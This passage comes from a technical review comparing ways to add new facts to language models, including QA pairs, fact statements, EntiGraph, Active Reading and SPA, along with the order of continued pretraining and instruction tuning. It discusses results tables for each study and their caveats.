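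Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, although the researchers increased the training data in proportion. The fall roughly followed a power law,

$$\text{accuracy} \approx c\,n^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of facts and $c$ and $b$ are positive constants. Under this rule, every tenfold increase in facts multiplies accuracy by the same fraction, $10^{-b}$. The largest runs used only one random seed, so the exact shape is uncertain. By contrast, it made no clear difference whether the facts concerned real subjects, fictional ones or a character that the model was supposed to play.

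These results come from small datasets repeated many times. The 777 pairs covered 20 facts, about 39 pairs per fact, and the models went through them 100 times. The results may not carry over to continued pretraining on hundreds of millions of tokens, the scale Yang and colleagues used. The six tests also didn't measure what the models lost.

### Better questions about German law

QA pairs can also fail, depending on the kind of question. Bashir and colleagues compared two sets of pairs generated from German statutes. For the standard set, they used one prompt to ask GPT-4 for questions that arose naturally from a section of law. For the difficulty-graded set, they used separate prompts for four kinds of question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on each set for seven epochs with the same LoRA settings.

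The table gives accuracy in percent. BGB is the German Civil Code, and LegalMC4 is a collection of legal documents from the web. For the LegalMC4 questions, the prompt includes a passage from the document. GPT-4.1 judged the open answers.

| Model and training data | LegalMC4, open | BGB, open | LegalMC4, multiple choice | BGB, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 43.0 | 39.2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
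| Llama, standard QA | 35.4 | 37.6 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
| Llama, graded QA | 55.4 | 59.2 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| Gemma, original | 38.7 | 36.8 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| Gemma, standard QA | 41.8 | 46.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemma, graded QA | 54.5 | 76.4 | 71.2 | 75.1 |

Standard pairs lowered Llama's open-answer accuracy on LegalMC4 by 7.6 points, which is more than sampling error would usually produce on 732 questions. Llama's 1.6-point fall on the BGB questions could easily be chance. Gemma improved with the same data. Graded pairs helped both models on all four tests and raised Gemma's score on open BGB questions by 39.6 points.

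Section 857 of the Civil Code, under which possession passes to the heir, illustrates how the two sets differ. In the standard set, the question is which provision governs the inheritance of possession, and the answer is "BGB § 857". Because this answer omits the rule, answer-only loss would train the model to recall the section number but not its meaning. At the first level of the graded set, the question is what happens to a dead person's possessions, and the answer states the rule and cites the section.

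Second-level questions are worded as a client would ask them, without naming any law. In one example, a sole heir asks whether he must wait for a court before he can use his brother's belongings. In a third-level example, an acquaintance removes valuables from a dead tenant's flat before the heir arrives, and the model has to decide who possessed them. Fourth-level questions require several sections at once, but they made up under 2% of the final pairs and probably explain little of the gain.

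The graded set was also larger, with 23,905 pairs after review, compared with 15,734 unreviewed pairs in the standard set. Training lasted seven epochs on each set, so the models trained on graded data saw about 50% more examples. The published standard prompt also leaves the Civil Code out of its list of laws, although the example above comes from that code. Bashir and colleagues credit the question types with adding variety and the reviewer with removing errors, but they didn't test either one alone. Reviewing the standard set and training on equal numbers of pairs would help separate the causes.

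The 39.6-point gain also doesn't measure how many new facts Gemma learned, because the training data didn't include the sections used in the test. Training may have taught Gemma to apply what it already knew of a famous legal code, or to write the kind of answer the judge expected. The gain was only 8.1 points on BGB multiple-choice questions, where writing style doesn't matter, which suggests that some of the larger gain came from the form of the answers.

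Both models kept their general knowledge, with MMLU scores falling by at most one point, but the study did not test instruction following.

### When one fact gets most of the questions

Uneven coverage can leave facts out, and Bhushan and colleagues found that it can also lead a model to give the answer to a different question. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on ten long articles from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, using RAFT and PA-RAG, two earlier methods that rely on QA pairs. The generated pairs contained twice as many words as the articles, and PA-RAG added four more answers to each question.

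One article on the risks of AI gives similar space to a short-term risk, that a public backlash will block useful technology, and a long-term one, that people will come to depend on AI and lose their skills. Bhushan and colleagues print an example in which three questions are about the backlash and one is about the loss of skills. A model can get three of the four right by associating any question about AI risk in this article with the backlash, so training does little to make it attend to the words "long-term". When asked about long-term risks, the trained models often described short-term ones.

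Before training, Mistral correctly answered 17.6% of the closed-book questions about the ten articles. That fell to 11.7% after RAFT and 10.8% after PA-RAG. Training also lowered accuracy when the prompt included the source text. On questions for which the search system had found the right passage, the original model scored 82.3%, compared with 68.0% after RAFT and 59.0% after PA-RAG. The trained models sometimes answered about short-term risks when the passage in the prompt described long-term ones.

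The skew is a plausible cause of these losses, but probably not the only one. Bhushan and colleagues give examples of it but don't report how many wrong answers it produced. Chat Vector, a weight-merging method that doesn't depend on QA pairs to cover the documents, also reduced Mistral's closed-book score to 11.7%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score hardly changed after RAFT or PA-RAG, but it started at only 4.1% and couldn't fall far. On the five-chapter technical manual, the same two QA-based methods raised Mistral's closed-book accuracy from 53.7% to 56.9% and 64.2%.

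## Fact statements and rewritten documents as training data

When a generator writes questions, the facts it selects determine what the model trains on and how often. A developer can make the data depend less on what the generator selects by having it list every fact in a document and restate each one, or rewrite whole documents many times from different angles.

### Covering a document fact by fact

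Mecklenburg and colleagues found in *Injecting New Knowledge into Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) that writing question-answer pairs from a list of facts covered new material more evenly than writing pairs up to a set number of tokens. Yang and colleagues note that the study showed no improvement beyond simple question answering, and *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) cites it as evidence that fine-tuning had trouble matching retrieval.

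In *Knowledge-Instruct*, four Microsoft researchers kept the list of facts and dropped the questions. Their method has six steps, shown here on the Tellwick notice:

1. The generator lists the document's entities, such as Tellwick Pumps, the returns desk, Leith and Ruth Dalgleish.
2. It extracts the facts about each entity. The researchers then prompt it again, several times, for facts it missed.
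3. It adds context, so that every fact names its entity. "Refunds above £500 need the manager's signature" becomes a sentence that mentions Tellwick Pumps.
4. It removes facts that repeat one another.
5. It paraphrases each remaining fact several times.
6. A simple program attaches a prompt from a fixed list, such as "Tell me a fact about Ruth Dalgleish." The paraphrased fact is the target answer.

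The prompt in the last step contains almost none of the fact, so answer-only loss covers nearly all of it, rather than only the part that would answer a specific question. However, the same prompt has dozens of correct answers, so the model can learn which facts belong to the entity but not which one to give.

The researchers tested the method mainly on Companies, a dataset about 23 fictional firms. GPT-4o wrote 690 open questions and, for each firm, an overview, a product catalogue and a quarterly financial report. They also used PopQA, which covers obscure facts from Wikipedia, and MultiHop-RAG, which contains questions that require several news articles to answer. The table gives closed-book accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

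| Training data | Companies | PopQA | MultiHop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 13.2 | 22.4 |
| Original documents | 4.2 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| Each document rephrased 100 times | 17.7 | 49.2 | 41.2 |
| Entity-based text (EntiGraph) | 53.5 | 73.4 | 50.6 |
| Fact statements | 81.8 | 76.8 | 56.5 |

Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, reached 86.2% on Companies with fact statements.

Rephrasing every document 100 times did far worse than paraphrasing every fact a handful of times, so the number of wordings can't explain these results. One possible reason, which Zhao and colleagues proposed for their own articles, is that a fact deep inside a document follows a long passage that the test question doesn't supply. A fact statement, by contrast, follows only a short prompt.

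The training procedures also differed. The researchers mixed general instruction examples into the fact data and trained in a single stage, which also preserved most of Llama's general abilities. They trained the other models on plain text first and then tuned them to follow instructions. The EntiGraph model answered more of the Companies questions before this tuning than after it, so some of the 28-point gap comes from the tuning rather than the data. On PopQA, the gap was only 3.4 points. The Companies questions may also favour fact statements because catalogues and financial reports break up easily into separate facts.

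Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model, was good enough as the generator. It extracted more facts from the Companies documents than GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o did, though many were reworded repeats that had not been filtered out. These repeats acted as extra paraphrases and helped the trained model, but they also added training tokens.

### Why several wordings help

Next-token training raises the probability of a fact after the particular words that came before it. Suppose $f$ is the name "Ruth Dalgleish", and $c_1, \dots, c_K$ are the words that precede it in $K$ different statements of the refund rule. The part of the loss that concerns the name is then

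$$L_f = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln P_\theta(f \mid c_k).$$

If the training data states a fact in only one wording, the model can reduce this loss by memorising that string of words, which may not help it answer a test question worded differently. With many wordings, memorising one string lowers only one term of the loss, while learning the link between the refund rule and the name lowers every term. Varied word order also works against the reversal curse, because the name comes last in some sentences and the amount comes last in others. This account is simplified, though it fits O'Neill and colleagues' finding that models trained on fixed formats could recite facts but not use them.

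Rewording a single sentence soon brings little further benefit. *Knowledge-Instruct* trained Llama on the Companies facts with zero to five paraphrases of each. Accuracy rose with the number of paraphrases but began to level off at about three. There is a limited number of ways to state that Ruth Dalgleish signs for large refunds, and none of them connects her with Leith, a link that readers of the notice have to infer.

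### EntiGraph: writing about relations

Yang and colleagues generated their 455 million synthetic tokens with EntiGraph, a method they designed to write out such links. They first prompted the generator for a summary of each document and a list of its people, places, objects and concepts. They then gave it the whole document and the names of two of these entities. The generator rewrote the document twice, emphasizing a different entity each time, and then discussed how the two interact. Yang and colleagues repeated this step for every pair of entities in each document, and used a similar prompt for some groups of three.

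A document with $n$ entities has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 30 entities give 435 prompts. Each directs the generator to a different part of the content, which counters the uneven coverage that Alimaskina and colleagues saw.

EntiGraph adds no information that was not already in the documents, so its success needs some explanation. Yang and colleagues propose that it rearranges the information into a form that is easier to learn. They model a document collection as a graph, in which entities are points and the relations stated in the source are links. Each step picks two entities at random, finds the shortest chain of links between them, and adds a direct link from the first entity to every other one on the chain. If a given relation has probability $q$ of being added at each step, the chance that the model has seen it after $t$ steps is

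$$1-(1-q)^t.$$

Relations on many chains have a high $q$ and appear early, while others may take a very long time. Averaging over all of them gives a curve made of several exponentials, which rises quickly, then slows, then flattens. Yang and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind, with three exponentials, to their measured accuracy:

$$y(x) = 64.55 - 13.84\,(0.9989)^x - 8.47\,(0.8961)^x - 3.93\,(0.0546)^x.$$

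Here $x$ is the number of synthetic tokens in millions and $y$ is the percentage accuracy on questions about QuALITY, the collection of 265 articles and books. Of the three terms that shrink as $x$ grows, the first halves about every 630 million tokens, the second every 6 million and the third every quarter of a million. Past about 50 million tokens, nearly all further improvement comes from the first. The curve gives 48.0% at 10 million tokens, 52.2% at 100 million and 56.2% at 455 million.

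The fitted curve levels off at 64.5%, above the 60.35% that the untrained model scored with retrieval. But the slowest term had shrunk by only 39% when the data ended, so the 64.5% ceiling is an extrapolation. A formula with seven adjustable numbers would fit many smooth rising trends, so the good fit is weak evidence for the theory behind it. The theory assumes that a model remembers a relation after reading it once, but the experiments on repeated exposure suggest that models need to see a fact many times.

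GPT-4 scored 51.30% without the documents, while the much smaller model trained on its output scored 56.22%, so copying what GPT-4 already knew about these texts can't fully explain the smaller model's score. The researchers also checked some of the synthetic text against a few of the books and found no errors, though the check was small and the generator was strong.

To score each question, they sampled 64 responses, discarded any without a readable answer letter, and picked one of the rest at random. This suits a test of knowledge, but the scores don't show whether the model tends to ignore the requested format.

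Accuracy improved more slowly with plain rephrasing. Yang and colleagues used three prompts, which asked for language suited to a toddler, Wikipedia or a scholar, and stopped at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear. QA pairs were a stronger alternative and reached similar accuracy with 28 million tokens. But they cost more than $5,000 to generate because each request included a whole article and produced relatively little text.

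### Active Reading: strategies for each document

EntiGraph applies the same procedure to every document, but a timeline may suit a history article better than a discussion of paired entities. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had the generator propose its own strategies for studying each document, such as paraphrasing, self-testing, drawing analogies and linking to related knowledge. The generator then applied each strategy separately to produce training text. In a task-specific version, it first generated questions like those the model would be tested on.

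The researchers trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 deliberately obscure questions with answers in Wikipedia. The FinanceBench questions in the table ask for facts from company filings.

| Training data | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
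| QA pairs | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| No training, source document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

On SimpleWikiQA, the trained model scored as well without the relevant article as the original model did with it. That score leaves room for improvement, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama given the article scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, the trained model scored 18 points below the model that could read the filing.

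Lin and colleagues tested whether Active Reading wins because it covers more of the source. They had a judge model look for the answers to 100 SimpleWikiQA questions in each method's synthetic text. All the methods eventually covered most of the answers, and QA pairs covered the most. So even when the training data contains an answer, how the data presents it makes a large difference.

Lin and colleagues suggest that Active Reading works better because its texts are more varied. They shared fewer word sequences with one another than paraphrases or QA pairs did. Variety can't explain every difference, because paraphrases and QA pairs were both highly repetitive and still ended 22 points apart on SimpleWikiQA. QA pairs probably did better partly because they resemble the test.

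### SPA: seven fixed prompts

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, found that a fixed set of prompts can do as well as strategies invented for each document. They wrote seven, drawing on research into how people learn. The prompts ask the generator to

- explain the key concepts
- organise them in a mind map
- infer what follows from the text
- write questions and answers that need critical thinking
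- write a case study
- write a discussion between two readers
- explain the text as a teacher would.

Each prompt produces an equal share of the tokens and instructs the generator to use only information from the source. The table compares SPA with other methods at the same number of tokens. The target model was Llama 3 8B on two of the tests and Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD, a set of short questions about Wikipedia passages.

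| Training data | SQuAD, 120M tokens | QuALITY, 455M tokens | MultiHop-RAG, 15M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 39.3 | 73.2 |
| Rephrased passages | 86.9 | – | – |
| QA pairs | 89.6 | 52.3 | – |
| SEAL | 74.2 | – | – |
| EntiGraph | – | 56.2 | 84.3 |
| Active Reading | 90.3 | 51.8 | 84.4 |
| SPA | 91.3 | 57.0 | 88.4 |

SPA scored highest on every benchmark, but some of its leads are small. With 974 SQuAD questions, sampling error alone is nearly two points either way, so QA pairs, Active Reading and SPA are nearly tied. The EntiGraph score on QuALITY was reported by Yang and colleagues, who used text generated by GPT-4 Turbo. The other methods used gpt-oss-120b, a cheaper model, so SPA matched EntiGraph with a weaker generator. SPA's clearest lead is four points on MultiHop-RAG, though its lead over EntiGraph there was only 1.2 points when the target model was Qwen2.5-7B.

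Before training, Llama 3 8B scored 73.2% on MultiHop-RAG in this study, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 22.4% in *Knowledge-Instruct*. The two models are similar in size and ability, so most of the difference must come from the choice of questions, the prompts or the grading.

Tang and colleagues also varied the prompt set, using 22 million tokens on SQuAD each time. Results ranged from 79.0% to 85.5% with a single prompt and reached 87.7% with all seven. Using only the implications and question-and-answer prompts gave 88.2%. Combining different kinds of text clearly helped, but the exact number of prompts seems to matter little.

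### What happened to the reinforcement-trained generator

SEAL, the weakest trained method on SQuAD, uses reinforcement learning to improve the generator. The generator writes training text, a copy of the target model trains on it, and the copy's accuracy on questions about the passages becomes the generator's reward. SEAL beat both SPA and Active Reading with the smallest amounts of training text, but its accuracy levelled off as the amount grew. At 120 million tokens, it was 12.6 points below plain rephrasing.

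Tang and colleagues read some of SEAL's output and found many near-copies. They also measured how much each method's text compressed, since repetitive text compresses more. SEAL's text compressed by a factor of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for QA pairs, 5.1 for rephrased passages, 4.4 for SPA and 4.2 for Active Reading. They call this repetitiveness diversity collapse, and argue that training the generator on its own most successful outputs narrows it to a few patterns.

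The finding is plausible, but it rests on one reinforcement-trained method and on text from five SQuAD passages. SEAL's original setting used only five samples per passage, and its reward did not encourage variety across thousands of samples. A reward that included variety might avoid the problem. Variety alone also doesn't determine how well a method scores, since QA pairs were much more repetitive than rephrased passages and still scored almost three points higher.

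### Token budgets

*Knowledge-Instruct* needs about half a dozen wordings of each fact, while the other methods produce hundreds or thousands of tokens for every token in the source. The table shows how much text each method generates per source document.

| Study and test | Source documents | Synthetic text | Synthetic text per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, MultiHop-RAG | 609 news articles | 15M tokens | 25,000 tokens |
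| Tang and colleagues, SQuAD | 200 short passages | 120M tokens | 600,000 tokens |
| Lin and colleagues, SimpleWikiQA | about 6,000 Wikipedia articles | 4B words | about 670,000 words |
| Yang and colleagues, QuALITY | 265 articles and books | 455M tokens | 1.7M tokens |

The SQuAD passages average only about 150 tokens, so the budget was 4,000 synthetic tokens per original token, compared with 350 on QuALITY. That may be why plain rephrasing did so well on SQuAD. A passage that short contains few facts, and hundreds of thousands of tokens of rephrasing will cover each one many times.

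Training on this scale is practical for one small collection but harder to justify for documents that change every week. At Yang and colleagues' training speed, two passes over their 455 million tokens would have taken about 41 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors.

Most of the improvement also comes from the first few tens of millions of tokens. On SQuAD, SPA reached 87.7% with 22 million tokens and 91.3% with 120 million. On QuALITY, it reached 52.3% with 27 million tokens and 57.0% with 455 million, a gain of 4.7 points from 17 times as much text. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-4o at the 27-million-token budget added 3.2 points. A developer can therefore pay for a better generator or for more text. Text from gpt-oss-120b cost about a fiftieth as much as text from GPT-4 Turbo, but a larger corpus takes longer to train on.

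### Where more text stops helping

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, ran the most direct test of these limits. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on up to 700 million tokens about the QuALITY texts, using QA pairs, rephrased documents, EntiGraph and Active Reading. Each method, used alone, levelled off below the accuracy of retrieval. Lin and colleagues had found that Active Reading kept improving up to 4 billion words, but they spread those words over many more documents. The two results may be compatible, because Han and colleagues used more synthetic text per document.

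The studies conflict more directly on whether QA pairs or documents work better. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the data, Han and colleagues found that QA pairs worked better than all three kinds of document, the reverse of Lin and colleagues' result. Han and colleagues think the answers explain the difference. Their answers included a short explanation, and accuracy was poor when they trained on answers without one. Their test also asked the model for a short explanation before its final choice, so training on explained answers gave it practice in the test's format.

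Evidence about generator strength is mixed too. Using a 70-billion-parameter generator improved Han and colleagues' documents by 4.5% on average at 88 million tokens, but their QA pairs by only 0.1%. Yet in Tang and colleagues' comparison, QA pairs from GPT-4 Turbo scored 53.0% and those from gpt-oss-120b 47.5%. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Active Reading scored lower on SimpleWikiQA with the stronger generator (62.3%) than with the 8-billion-parameter model (66.3%). A small generator may work well for encyclopedia articles and poorly for long stories, but no one has tested that explanation directly.

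Han and colleagues raised the limit on accuracy by mixing equal amounts of QA pairs and Active Reading documents from the larger generator. Accuracy kept rising by a similar amount with each doubling of the data, up to 67.0% at 700 million tokens, slightly above retrieval at about 65%. Mixing different kinds of documents without QA pairs gave almost no benefit.

Han and colleagues tested what the QA pairs contributed by replacing them with pairs about medical records, which contain nothing about the QuALITY texts. This mixture still beat documents alone, so the model must have learned some general skill from the QA pairs, such as how to recall a stored fact and reason to an answer. Pairs about the QuALITY texts worked better still, so the model learned facts from those as well. SPA's best two-prompt combination is a similar mixture, with one prompt for implications and one for questions and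 answers.

Han and colleagues then varied the documents by telling the model, in the Active Reading prompt, to focus on a particular generated question. This spread the documents over more topics, and the trained model beat retrieval by 4.4% in relative terms. The full method also beat retrieval in five of six combinations of two models and three tests, all except Qwen3 8B on FinanceBench.

Larger models need less text. Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that Qwen3 14B would need 102 synthetic tokens per original token to match retrieval on QuALITY, while Qwen3 1.7B would need 813. Their runs in this comparison stopped at 88 million tokens, about 50 per original token, so both figures are extrapolations, the second much further beyond the data.

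The number of documents also limits accuracy. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, accuracy on the original SimpleWikiQA questions fell substantially, even though the larger set was still under 2% of Wikipedia. The wrong answers were often close to correct. For example, when asked who won a certain award in 2010, one model named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year.

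They recovered the lost accuracy by making the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, 30 times larger and by mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied Active Reading to all 6 million articles, producing a trillion tokens, or about 170,000 per article. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the full test from which SimpleWikiQA comes, up from 7.3%. Llama 3.1 405B, a model fifty times its size, scored 17.1%. Training on only the relevant articles had produced a score of 66.3% on SimpleWikiQA, but some of the difference is because the full test includes questions without a Wikipedia source.

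## Adding facts before instruction tuning

Developers usually continue pretraining a base model on the new documents and then instruction-tune it, because learning the documents does not by itself make the model an assistant.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes adapting DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research, gives the usual reason for this order, which is that continued pretraining supplies the knowledge and instruction tuning shapes how the model uses it. The effects of the two stages overlap, since QA pairs can teach facts and plain text can change behaviour. The main advantage of tuning last is that no later training on documents can damage the instruction tuning, though the tuning may damage the model's knowledge of the new facts.

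### What the order requires

Adding facts before instruction tuning requires a base model, which companies don't always release. Kou and colleagues left Phi-4-mini out of their base-model comparison because only an instruct version exists. For such cases, *IKnow* (2025) proposes training the instruct model and writing the pretraining exercises as dialogues, to help the model keep its ability to follow instructions.

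The developer also needs good instruction data, and the makers of the best models keep theirs private. According to *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues, 2024), Meta tuned Llama 3 on 10 million hand-annotated examples. A developer who redoes the tuning without such data may get a model that follows instructions less well than the maker's instruct model.

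After training Llama 3 8B on EntiGraph text, Yang and colleagues instruction-tuned it on about 250 million tokens from UltraChat, an open collection of conversations. They evaluated it with AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to GPT-4's. Tuning raised the win rate from 0% to about 6%, but the model was still a fairly weak assistant. Llama 2 Chat 13B, from the previous generation, scored 7.7%.

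Choosing a small set of excellent examples probably won't solve this. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared several ways of selecting a subset of an instruction dataset. The subsets improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset gave the best IFEval scores. Instruction following seems to depend on training on many kinds of instruction.

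Open post-training recipes reduce this problem. Tulu 3, for example, includes its instruction data, preference data and training code. A developer can run the recipe on a base model with and without new facts, and test how the tuning affects those facts.

### Whether the facts survive the tuning

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining the OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models on 6 billion tokens of educational web pages crawled after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They then applied the same Tulu 3 tuning to both the original and the updated version of each model. They tested the models on Daily Oracle, a set of true-or-false and multiple-choice questions generated from daily news.

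Before tuning, continued pretraining on the new text raised OLMo2-7B's accuracy on questions about events after its cutoff by 12.2 points for true-or-false and 5.8 for multiple choice. Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.9 and 3.1 points. After supervised fine-tuning, both models still scored higher than versions not trained on that text. Preference tuning then raised OLMo2-7B's score further and slightly lowered Llama's. This difference may be due to chance, because scores moved by more than a point when Öncel and colleagues repeated the continued pretraining of two smaller models.

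This is good evidence that knowledge can survive a full tuning recipe, but the knowledge was unusually robust. Only about 1% of the questions came from articles in the training text, so the models must have learned most of the answers from other coverage of the same events. A rule that appears in only one company notice has no other coverage unless the developer generates it.

Starting from a base model also doesn't prevent factual forgetting. On true-or-false questions about events before the cutoff, OLMo2-7B changed from wrong to right on 26.0% and from right to wrong on 9.3%. Across 191 comparisons of models and settings, each additional percentage point of newly correct answers came with about 0.6 points of newly wrong ones.

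Yang and colleagues used a more open-ended task to test whether facts learned from synthetic text survive instruction tuning. They asked their tuned EntiGraph model to summarise articles from the collection, giving it only the title and author. GPT-4 split each summary into separate claims and checked whether each was true and important to the article. When asked for more detail, a model trained on the raw articles mostly added false claims, while the EntiGraph model added important true claims and only a few more false ones. The EntiGraph model could also compare two articles by the same writer, although no synthetic document had discussed them together. The model could therefore use its facts after tuning, but the researchers didn't score summaries from an untuned version, so the experiment doesn't show how many facts it had lost.

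Tuning can reduce recall, as it did for the EntiGraph model in *Knowledge-Instruct*. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) suggests when this is likely. The researchers sorted fine-tuning examples into five groups by how well the model could already recall the facts in them. Beyond a certain amount of data, the tuned model's predictions diverged sharply from the original's and its accuracy fell, especially when the examples contained facts the original model recalled poorly.

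More instruction data improves IFEval scores, but more fine-tuning can damage knowledge, so the developer may face a conflict. The conflict may be milder with general instruction data, because the damage appeared in training on factual questions. General instruction data consists largely of tasks such as drafting and rewriting, which require fewer unfamiliar facts.

A model may also still hold facts that it recalls less well after tuning. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) started several tuning runs from the same Qwen 2 1.5B model, after continued pretraining on the documents. Varying the format of the tuning examples improved recall, as did sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly. The same stored knowledge can therefore produce different recall scores, depending on how well the tuning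 teaches the model to retrieve it.

Instruction tuning can also appear to add knowledge. Harmon and colleagues attribute part of the improvement they saw after tuning to easier retrieval, because base models often need carefully written prompts to produce facts they have learned. A fair test of whether added facts survive tuning therefore compares two tuned models, as Öncel and colleagues did, rather than a base model with its tuned version.

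### Teaching the facts before the skill

Tuning on unfamiliar facts can also teach a model to guess. If a training example asks when a person the model doesn't know was born and gives 1987 as the answer, the model learns to produce a plausible year for anyone. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues tried to prevent this by teaching the model the facts before the tuning examples that use them (*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, 2024).

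They worked with the base model Llama-3-8B and two LoRA adapters, which are sets of small added matrices. If $\theta_0$ is the original weights, the training ran in two steps:

1. Train a knowledge adapter $\Delta_{\text{know}}$ on paraphrased statements of the facts, so that the model's weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}}$.
2. Freeze that adapter and train a skill adapter $\Delta_{\text{skill}}$ on the task, such as writing biographies, with the weights at $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$.

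The researchers then removed the knowledge adapter and used $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$. They wanted the model to rely on what it knew from pretraining, so they didn't need to keep the training facts, many of which were about invented people.

After ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies, 32.7% of the model's claims about real people were correct. Fine-tuning on biographies of invented people reduced this to 15.4%. Teaching the model the facts about those invented people before fine-tuning it on the same biographies raised accuracy to 45.3%. This last model also made fewer claims per biography, which tends to raise accuracy, but it was still more accurate when the researchers compared models that made similar numbers of claims.

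Another of their tests is closer to knowledge injection. They trained two new knowledge adapters on conflicting facts about the same invented people. For example, Mira Telka is an astrophysicist in one version and an architect in the other. They then combined each adapter with a skill adapter that had not been trained with either one. The model's answers matched the attached knowledge adapter about 95% of the time.

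The skill adapter also stored almost none of the facts from its own training. Without a knowledge adapter, it correctly answered 4.0% of questions about the invented subjects in its training data, no better than a model that had never seen them. A model fine-tuned directly on the same data answered 58.0% correctly.

These results support teaching facts first, because later training is less likely to store facts or encourage guessing. They also suggest that facts and skills can come from separate training runs. But the 95% figure comes from short questions built from fixed templates, and each skill adapter learned a single task. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether a knowledge adapter would work as well with a general assistant, which has to follow many kinds of instruction.

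### Questions before documents

Also in 2024, Jiang and colleagues challenged the conventional order. They proposed that a model would learn more from a document if it had first been trained on the kinds of questions people ask about such documents. For example, an article on the film *Oppenheimer* mentions its editor in the middle of a long paragraph. A model already trained on questions about the editors of other films might store that detail more usefully.

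The experiment used Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, split into 1,720 training articles with question-answer pairs and 256 test articles. In every arrangement, the model trained on the test articles but never on questions about them. The table gives the percentage of test questions that the model answered exactly right without the article in its prompt.

| Training sequence | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
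|---|---|---|
| Test articles only | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then questions (the conventional order) | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| Questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
| All articles and questions mixed | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Questions mixed with training articles, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| Questions, then questions mixed with training articles, then test articles | 48.1 | – |

Putting questions first added only one point for the smaller model and eight for the larger one. The large gains came when training also paired the articles with their questions, so the model could learn how an article's wording relates to what people ask. The two had to be kept together, because training on the questions and then on the matching articles alone reduced accuracy on those questions from nearly 100% to about 30%.

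Jiang and colleagues tested several other explanations. To check whether the conventional order does badly because the model forgets the test articles while it learns the questions, they mixed those articles into the question stage, but accuracy stayed at 30.2%. To check whether the questions merely show the model which words matter, they gave extra weight to words that appeared in answers, which did not help either. The order within the mixed stage did affect accuracy, which was 38.2% when all three appearances of an article's questions came before all three appearances of the article, and 27.2% when the articles came first. When the training instead cycled through all the data three times, the gap was smaller, with 45.9% for questions first and 43.2% for articles first.

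Part of the headline gain comes from extra training. The conventional order used one pass over the questions, because more passes usually lowered accuracy, while the mixed stage used three. With one pass, the mixed stage reached 33.3%, only three points above the conventional order. The new order's main advantage may be that the model can benefit from more passes over the questions.

The practice carried over to other subjects. A 7B model that trained on questions and articles from other fields answered 36.9% of the film questions, compared with 23.6% for a model trained on the same data in the conventional order. This would suit an organisation that keeps receiving new documents, because it could train a model on questions about old documents and then add new ones without writing questions for each.

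Jiang and colleagues use "instruction tuning" to mean training on short factual QA pairs. They didn't train on general instructions or measure whether the model could follow them. Their best sequence ends with documents, and they had noticed that after several passes over raw documents, models struggled even to keep to a question-and-answer format. They added 64 QA pairs to the articles-only run to prevent this. An assistant trained in this sequence would probably need general instruction tuning afterwards, and no one knows how much of the gain would remain.

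Mixing documents and questions also did better than the conventional order in these experiments. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) took mixing much further by pretraining models from scratch on instructions and answers. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched them to web documents. A small model filled in the templates and took at least 80% of each answer directly from the document. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on this data gave better responses on three tests than models trained on the original documents. A developer who starts from someone else's base model can't redo its pretraining, but could still write new documents in this form.

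### Starting from the base or the instruct model

In 2024, Jindal and colleagues compared continued training from the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 8B. They trained each on up to 1 billion tokens from about 2 million news articles published between December 2023 and September 2024. To turn the updated base model into an assistant, they subtracted the original base model's weights from the original instruct model's and added the difference to the updated base model's weights, which avoided repeating the instruction tuning.

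The table shows prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval, in percent.

| News tokens | Instruct model, trained directly | Base model, trained, then difference added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| 100 million | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| 500 million | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| 1 billion | 22.6 | 37.5 |

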